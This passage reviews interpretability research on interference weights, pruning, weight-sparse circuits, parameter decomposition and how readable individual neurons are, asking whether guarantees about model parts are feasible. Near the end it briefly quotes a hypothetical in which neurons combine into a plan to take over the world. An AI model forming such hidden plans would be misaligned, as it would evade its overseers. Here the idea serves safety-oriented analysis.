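A virtual weight is the fixed dot product that links a feature s to a later feature t. Researchers call it virtual because the network doesn't store it. They compute it by multiplying the matrices between the two features. A full table of virtual weights would describe the connections for every input, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt. If most entries in the table were zero, a contract for feature t could list only the few features that affect it.

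But most entries can't be exactly zero in a crowded network. Suppose 10,000 features write to a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and 10,000 later features read from it. The table has 100 million entries, but only 20 million numbers determine them, because each of the 20,000 directions consists of 1,000 numbers. Training can't adjust each entry separately, so unrelated features end up connected. Interference weights are virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the model and exist because features share dimensions.

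Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated this with the 2022 toy model, in an informal note whose results they call preliminary. That model squeezes its features through a matrix W and rebuilds them with the transpose, so its virtual weights are the entries of

$$U = W^\top W$$

Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with weight 1 and to nothing else, which would make U the identity matrix. This is impossible with 100 features in 20 dimensions, because U has rank at most 20 and the identity matrix has rank 100. If all the feature directions have length 1, the argument behind the Welch bound implies that the 9,900 unwanted weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20.

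Olah and colleagues trained the toy model twice from different random starting points. The wanted weights were clearly positive both times, while the unwanted interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing runs might therefore help identify interference weights. However, the toy features were independent of one another. In the attack experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, correlated inputs led almost every run to learn the same arrangement, so interference could also look the same in every run.

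The note gives two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the model would ideally have. Under the second, a weight counts as interference if removing it does not raise the model's loss, which is its average error. Suppose a connection should have weight 1 but has weight 0.8. It contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, but it is a real weight under the second because the model does worse without it. Engineers could use the first definition to measure how large the errors are, but nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model. The second can be tested, and it produces a list of connections to delete.

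Deleting the smallest weights doesn't work in general as a way to remove unwanted connections. Olah and colleagues built a harder toy model in which the ideal connections link different features with varying strengths, and compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The wanted and unwanted weights then overlapped in size.

### 331 million weights in a tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They left out normalisation so that each path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices, and they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the neurons. They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions,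 features and outputs, including those through the four attention heads. The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights and, with an error term for what the transcoder misses, gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. The token before the final "E" is "IN", and the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the outputs is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A poor dictionary can't explain this connection, because it links one token directly to another without involving the transcoder.

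Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to an output token, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p(1-p)\right]$$

Here s is the strength of the source, which is 1 for a token that is present, and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. The average runs over 537 million tokens of training text. A large weight can be ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active. For example, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.00001 is about 2,300 times less effective than a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3, if both sources are equally common.

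Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. For a weight that leads to an output token, the change in loss on one prediction is

$$\Delta \ell = \ln\left(1 - p(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw \cdot [\text{the output token is correct}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN" in the training data, the second term is always 0 for that weight. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so removing this weight lowers the loss every time "IN" appears. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible capital-letter endings.

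The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights lead to pieces of Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script, and sorting moves those down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones. Across the whole model, the weights at the very top of the ranking are nearly all helpful, and in each group of connections the best of them is at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample.

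### Pruning leaves a dense model

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective. They measured loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. If loss rises by 0.01 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens falls by about 1%.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
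| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly among all the tokens would give 8.32. Most virtual weights therefore do very little on typical text. But the model left after removing 85% of them still has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When the researchers removed 99%, the number of weights fell to roughly the original model's parameter count, but the model performed much worse.

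A better way of choosing which weights to remove probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Many of these help only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of all the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. The 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description. Grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, might replace many weights with one.

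A list of the remaining weights could also mislead. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text. Position information arriving through attention nearly cancels these weights. Input from attention, combined with negative weights from other kinds of blank space, determines when the feature is active. An engineer who looked only at the direct weights would conclude that the feature tracks position.

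A more basic obstacle to using a pruned table as a specification for the original model is that the original has no parameter corresponding to a single virtual weight. Researchers can delete a virtual weight from the expanded model, but changing any entry of the original's matrices changes many virtual weights at once. The pruned model therefore only approximates the original, and a contract would still have to limit the effect of the deleted virtual weights.

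### Why a low average loss is not a guarantee

Olah and colleagues think safety researchers may be able to ignore interference weights for some goals but not others. They mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, but consider it quite likely that alignment research can concentrate on the wanted weights. They aren't fully convinced of this and say it needs serious scrutiny. They also suggest that understanding a model as a whole, instead of one prompt at a time, may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored.

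A small increase in average loss doesn't justify ignoring a weight in a guarantee. An average increase of 0.01 nats could mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that one prediction in a thousand gets worse by 10 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000.

Averaging the effect of a single weight has the same weakness. Suppose a weight raises the loss by 0.00001 nats on each of a million inputs and lowers it by 5 nats on one other. The total harm is 10 nats and the total benefit is 5, so the weight counts as harmful, even though it is important on that one input. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they needed a lot of data to tell whether its average effect was good or bad.

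A situation that arises once in 10 billion tokens has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample of 537 million. If a weight matters only in that situation, its measured effectiveness will most likely be zero, and it will be among the first removed. About 16 million of the 331 million weights had zero effectiveness. Most of them may well be useless, but the measurement can't distinguish those from weights that matter only in situations missing from the sample.

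An attacker can also look for inputs on which a seemingly harmless weight matters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has little effect on ordinary text because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. Suppose the weight is 3, which multiplies the odds of "utions" by about 20. If the attacker finds a context where the rest of the model gives "utions" a probability of 1%, the weight raises it to about 17%. An engineer who left the weight out of the description would predict 1%.

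If at most k source features are active, with values between −1 and 1, deleting connections can shift a reading by at most the sum of the k largest absolute values among the deleted weights. This bound is tight enough to be useful only if the description keeps every large weight. Pruning by effectiveness removes some of the largest weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions". Pruning by size keeps them, but it raised the loss much more in Turner and colleagues' experiment. So a description that is short and accurate on average may still have a very loose worst-case bound.

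### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, prevented most connections from forming instead of deleting them afterwards. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many of them.

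This is attractive for contracts because a zero weight is zero on every input, so if a neuron has no connection to a coordinate, no text can make it read that coordinate directly. The separation isn't complete, though, because normalisation still links all the values in the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of neurons and other units that could do the task with everything else held at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on general code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

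The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the string ends. Four of these components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, including those the circuit uses. A contract covering every input would therefore have to account for more than 30 other connections. This is far more manageable than in a dense model, though the numbers rise quickly for harder tasks.

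A second circuit shows how understanding a mechanism can reveal the conditions a contract must state. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by adding an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. A contract for this part would have to limit the length of the text and rule out stray brackets, conditions that testing on short, tidy programs wouldn't have revealed.

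Individual weights are also easier to describe in weight-sparse models, though most nonzero weights still have no short description that works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect on the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Averaged over ten samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on short stories. The figures for dense models were 1.5% for one trained on the same stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70M.

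Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If total size is fixed, setting more weights to zero makes a model's circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but they found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

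Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. A similar edit on another task worked less well. They call these results preliminary.

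### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A zero weight guarantees that a connection is absent, but a circuit found by pruning may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. These smaller circuits looked interpretable, but some did not accurately reflect how the model worked.

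In one test, Drori used the pruning method to look for a circuit that followed an absurd rule, completing phrases about a man with "is" and phrases about a woman with "when". There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with over 95% accuracy. A circuit for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour through what it removes.

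Even on sensible tasks, some units played a different role in the pruned model than in the original. In one circuit, a unit detected questions only after pruning. Another circuit omitted the attention pattern that the original model used to find a name.

The most revealing test for a contract used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that met the target on the training sentences, but many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun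 almost no probability on same-gender sentences, so an engineer who relied on one would have predicted the opposite of what the model does.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori now thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a harder test than most of Drori's, since it correctly predicted failures of the complete model.

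Other experiments suggest the problem isn't limited to one pruning method. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a model with sparse weights and extracted circuits by ranking units according to their estimated effect on a task. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit hardly reduced performance, or even improved it. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. But removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases, apparently because other pathways supported the same word. A contract that covered only the circuit would omit those pathways, and the old behaviour might remain after an engineer replaced the circuit.

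### Transcoders with few connections

Another way to get a short list of connections is to train the dictionary to have few of them. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025), a learned switch multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1, and training penalises switches that are on. Two latents are then connected either on every input or on none, so there is no need to choose a threshold afterwards. The dictionaries cover attention outputs as well as the layers of neurons, but the model still takes its attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original network.

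Drori tried this on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, and many latents and connections looked interpretable. The run Drori examined most closely had a median of about 100 connections per latent. Drori doubted that this gave much more insight than an ordinary dictionary and its largest virtual weights, and expected a clear gain only below about 20 connections.

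Reconstruction remained poor even with every switch on. Each layer takes the reconstructions of earlier layers as input, so errors build up. Many latents stopped activating during training. This also happened with ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way, so sparse connections can't be the only cause.

Feature splitting adds connections that a better dictionary might not need. If the dictionary has separate latents for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later latent that responds to any animal needs a connection from each. Memory is also an obstacle, because the number of switches grows with the square of the dictionary's size. With 10 million latents at each of two layers, there would be 100 trillion switches. Drori suggests considering only pairs that are often active together, which would save memory but could leave out connections that matter on rare inputs.

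A sparse table may also describe the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders on a toy network whose true circuits are known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. This agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues suspected about the missing steps in their Copenhagen example. Penalising connections wouldn't necessarily correct this error, since the one-step replacement can have fewer connections than the true circuit.

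### Decomposing the parameters themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's parameters, whereas dictionaries describe its activations and must then be related to the parameters. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version in 2025 as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the approach as splitting a network's parameters into components that add up to the original, are each as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. That paper's method, SPD, was easier to scale than APD, but researchers had applied it only to toy models and parts of language models.

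Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with a successor called VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum, called a subcomponent, reads along one direction v_c and writes along one direction u_c. The subcomponents can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

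A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance on the current input as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by some number between g and 1, so one with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be reduced by any amount or removed. Training penalises high importance values and any change that these reductions cause in the model's output.

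The result depends on which subcomponents are reduced together. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could wrongly leave out both, even though removing only one changes the output by 5. SPD therefore tests random combinations, and VPD also searches for the combination that does the most damage. A developer of parameter decomposition, commenting on Drori's findings, suspected that pruning exploits such cancellations, since it can select a set of removed units whose effects happen to add up to the desired answer.

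This requirement says that, on each input, removing any combination of parts outside a short list should not affect the result. It is more like a contract than like anything a sparse autoencoder optimises. The search covers worst-case combinations of parts, but it uses inputs from ordinary text rather than worst-case inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text without Δ under different conditions. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

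| Subcomponents used | Loss (nats) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The full set performs almost as well as the original model. Using only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so they are not quite sufficient even on typical text. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss when each method used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives, although VPD performed better under conditions it had not been trained for.

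The decomposition is much less reliable when an attacker chooses what to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the outputs of the original and altered models. It was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. So the supposedly unimportant parts can be removed in most combinations, but not all. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. One reason, given by the developer who commented on Drori's work, is that an unrestricted search can break even a correct explanation by exploiting random noise. But a part-by-part guarantee would have to cover a specified set of combinations, and this search doesn't provide a bound on the difference, because it found worse cases the longer it ran.

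VPD also applies to attention, which transcoders leave out. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues identified subcomponents that work together across several attention heads to find the previous token. As a proof of concept, they used their understanding of the subcomponents to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons. In their post announcing the method, they call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" to use at scale on models people care about.

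It may not remove interference weights, though. Turner and colleagues point out that when one subcomponent writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, multiplying the two gives a virtual weight that will have similar interference. Olah and colleagues question the more basic assumption that the parameters are a sum of separate pieces. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4, which is wrong for both. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but Olah and colleagues think this becomes less natural when features share a weight only partly.

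### Results on larger models

Yan and colleagues tested a cheaper method on larger models. Their sparse weight decomposition approximates a trained matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method starts from existing weights, so it needs little or no text. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix at a time in several models, the largest of which was Qwen3.5-27B. For the same accuracy, its circuits had fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified form of VPD. They left the original VPD out of that comparison because it did not reproduce the model's behaviour accurately enough.

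When only one matrix is replaced, errors don't build up from layer to layer. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for an equally sparse model trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text. But this training adjusts the parts to one another's errors and produces a new model whose circuits may differ from the original's.

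They also tested whether editing one unit affects unrelated behaviour. Using the direction that one unit reads, they changed GPT-2's original weights to make the model more likely to give "down" as the opposite of "up". The edit had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts, and less than a standard fine-tuning method that changed the answer by a similar amount. It could still have side effects on prompts they didn't test.

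However, Yan and colleagues found that many pairs of units feeding the same layer of neurons interacted through the neurons' nonlinearity, so knowing the connections, even when there are few, isn't enough to predict the result of changing two units at once.

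## How much large language models share neurons and dimensions

Interference limits guarantees about a language model only to the extent that the model stores overlapping features, and the evidence that models do this seems mixed. The vectors they use for words overlap heavily, but most of their neurons, when examined closely, seem to have a single function that a person can describe.

### Overlap between token vectors

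The last step of a language model uses a matrix with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final state of the residual stream. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is common, but the stream often has only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlaps between vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. When every vector is scaled to length 1, the mean squared overlap falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the stream. The typical overlap therefore falls roughly as 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times the width.

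The geometry behind the Welch bound would produce the same pattern in any large, well-spread set of vectors. The result is still informative because a model could have avoided overlap by giving its most common tokens separate directions and the rest almost no length. Liu and colleagues also looked at the vectors' lengths and concluded that the models don't do this.

To find out whether overlap affects performance, they adapted the 2022 toy model. They made some features much more common than others, as some words are, and adjusted weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network stored only the common features, and its loss depended on how often the ignored ones occurred. With strong superposition, it stored all the features, and the loss came from interference, so it fell as 1/m along with the squared overlaps.

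In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, where m is the model's width, so doubling the width nearly halved it. If the models stored only common tokens, the loss should fall much more slowly, given how word frequencies are distributed. This is indirect evidence for strong superposition. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the toy model has no layers that process information, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that errors from the language models' layers shrink at a similar rate.

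Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. If they are right, better performance and cleaner interfaces may be competing goals. In their toy model, rare features tended to have larger overlaps than common ones. If the same is true of language models, a rare safety-critical feature might be among the most exposed to interference.

### The cat-and-car neuron

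The best-known evidence for superposition has long come from neurons. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who first presented that evidence, now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that researchers had mistaken orderly generalisation for arbitrary packing. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as detecting V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

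A contract for this neuron could name "V-shaped outline" as its input. That would be better than "cat or car", but the neuron alone still wouldn't distinguish cats from cars. Any part that uses it to recognise cats must also use other neurons to rule out cars and pool tables, and that part's contract would have to include those neurons.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of a circuit in superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons and retrievable by later neurons. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

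Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the rest of InceptionV1 to the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when the network had newer architectural features and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. If this holds for other networks, engineers could make neurons easier to interpret through ordinary design choices.

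The remaining mixtures come mostly from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings one step at a time. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata describing another neuron, which responded mostly to "pr" but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali both led back to "pr".

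### Audits of language models

Neurons in many recent language models take two readings from the normalised residual stream x and multiply them:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)\,\langle u_i, x\rangle$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and its input acts as a gate that opens when the input is positive. The neuron then adds a_i w_i to the stream, where w_i is a fixed vector. The second reading can have either sign, so a_i can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of its range, or pole, can have its own meaning.

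In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These figures look like a large advance on 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. thezvi objects that the two figures aren't comparable, because the earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and used a different standard of success. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the improvement is real if the new judgments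 are sound.

Those judgments depend partly on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages vary with this threshold. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, but it also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. An auditor who counts the weak activations may conclude that the neuron has several related jobs.

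### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, replaced some of these judgments with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss were originally 2 nats, it would rise by 0.058 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

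The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different inputs, so a neuron that does almost nothing on one sentence may be essential on the next. The experiment therefore doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by how earlier neurons caused them and how later ones used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the others. Some were still polysemantic, including one whose main role involved Colorado and whose rare second role involved tornadoes. A contract for that neuron that mentioned only Colorado would be correct on nearly all text but wrong on text about tornadoes.

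AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
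- The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easier than it sounds, because a passage about Colorado is easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about Utah. False alarms are also common for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time, both when it fires and when it doesn't. Of 1,000 passages, the description would flag about 51, and only about one of those would make the neuron fire.

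The simulation is stronger evidence because it measures an effect on the model's behaviour. Heap and colleagues showed with randomised transformers that a description can score well on detection for reasons that have little to do with what a network has learned.

The third test supports the descriptions, since they worked beyond the range of the sample. But it also shows that even the largest activation in 10 billion tokens is not a safe upper limit to write into a contract, because someone can exceed it with ordinary typing.

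### What each neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output, whereas most audits start from the inputs that make it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic by its inputs because it fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

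Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even at this low rate, it can happen in several neurons on the same token, because many are active together. If 1,000 neurons were strongly active and the rate was 1% for each, about ten would be adding something unrelated to their main contribution.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This would help with contracts, since a direction named at one layer could keep its name at the next. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. A contract about one fact would therefore have to cover many small contributions.

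Neurons have two advantages over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They are part of the model, so they don't depend on the random seed used to train an autoencoder. Their contributions also add up exactly to the layer's output (apart from any fixed offset), so there is no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are also as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents, which removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

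Selected neurons are also useful in practice, though they should not be relied on alone as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that these neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering directions.

### What counts as one meaning

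Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata answers that polysemanticity often reflects the observer's failure to find the right explanation. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that a network groups meanings because they are similar in how the network processes them, and that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. But an imaginative observer can find something in common between almost any two things. The description "V-shaped" is convincing because it also fits the pool table and the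 bullet train, and because round shapes have the opposite effect. A description that only summarised the known examples would deserve much less trust.

For a contract, what the engineer can state about a neuron matters more than the dispute over the word "meaning". A contract needs both an assumption about the neuron's inputs and a guarantee about its output. The "John" neuron has a simple guarantee, because it always writes along the same line, but a complicated assumption, because the inputs that activate it have little in common. The V-shape neuron has a simple assumption but a complicated guarantee if later parts use it for both cats and cars. A single score for how readable a neuron is doesn't show whether the assumption or the guarantee is difficult to state.

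Nanda's second objection concerns combinations of neurons. He expects that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, guaranteeing a complete picture will be hard. In his example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more.

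Cammarata expects neurons to get easier to understand as more of them are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. Tigges and colleagues' circuits are a step in this direction because they show how neurons combine, but they describe only combinations that occur in the text the researchers examined. Ruling out a harmful combination on every allowed input would need the kind of bound that compact proofs provide for much smaller networks.

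Many neurons are also unexplained. If 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, about 92,000 do not. These may be harmless or have a few related meanings each, but a guarantee has to cover them either way.

### Readable neurons in a narrow stream

A model can have both readable neurons and heavily overlapping token vectors, because these properties concern different parts of the model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons (6,400 in each of its 48 layers), but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so there are 192 neurons for every dimension they write to.

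The output vectors of those neurons must therefore overlap, whatever each neuron represents. If every vector has length 1, the sum of a vector's squared overlaps with all the others is at least 191 on average. Counting only vectors from the same layer, the average is at least 3.

Some of this overlap is harmless. If 100 neurons all write "John" along the same direction, they reinforce one another without interfering. In principle, the neurons could form 1,600 such groups, each with its own perpendicular direction. But then the stream could carry only 1,600 separate meanings, and the audits suggest that there are far more. If 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, that is about 215,000 neurons. Even if every 100 of them shared a meaning, there would be about 2,150 meanings, too many for perpendicular directions. Later layers might free up room by erasing some meanings before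 others arrive. Still, the case for superposition in the stream gets stronger as researchers find more distinct meanings among the neurons.

Rotated features can make neurons polysemantic without superposition. A 2024 post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists two other ways this can happen. Conversely, a network can have perfectly readable neurons and still mix their outputs when it adds them to a crowded residual stream.

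When neurons fire strongly, there is usually a describable reason. Each neuron takes its readings from the residual stream, so if interference often overwhelmed those readings, neurons would often fire strongly without such a reason. This suggests that the gates filter out much of the interference on typical text, as the ReLU does in the toy model.

The activations that make neurons readable are far less sparse than the worst-case recovery theorems require. If GPT-2 XL could also do without the weakest 92.2% of its activations, about 24,000 would remain on each token. With 1,600 dimensions and the smallest possible overlaps, the coherence condition guarantees recovery of at most 20 active features, and no decoder can recover every combination of more than 800 active features. The model can still work well because later layers only need to recover the particular sums they use, not every neuron's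 activation, but an engineer can't derive a clean interface from sparsity alone.

### Weak activations in a guarantee

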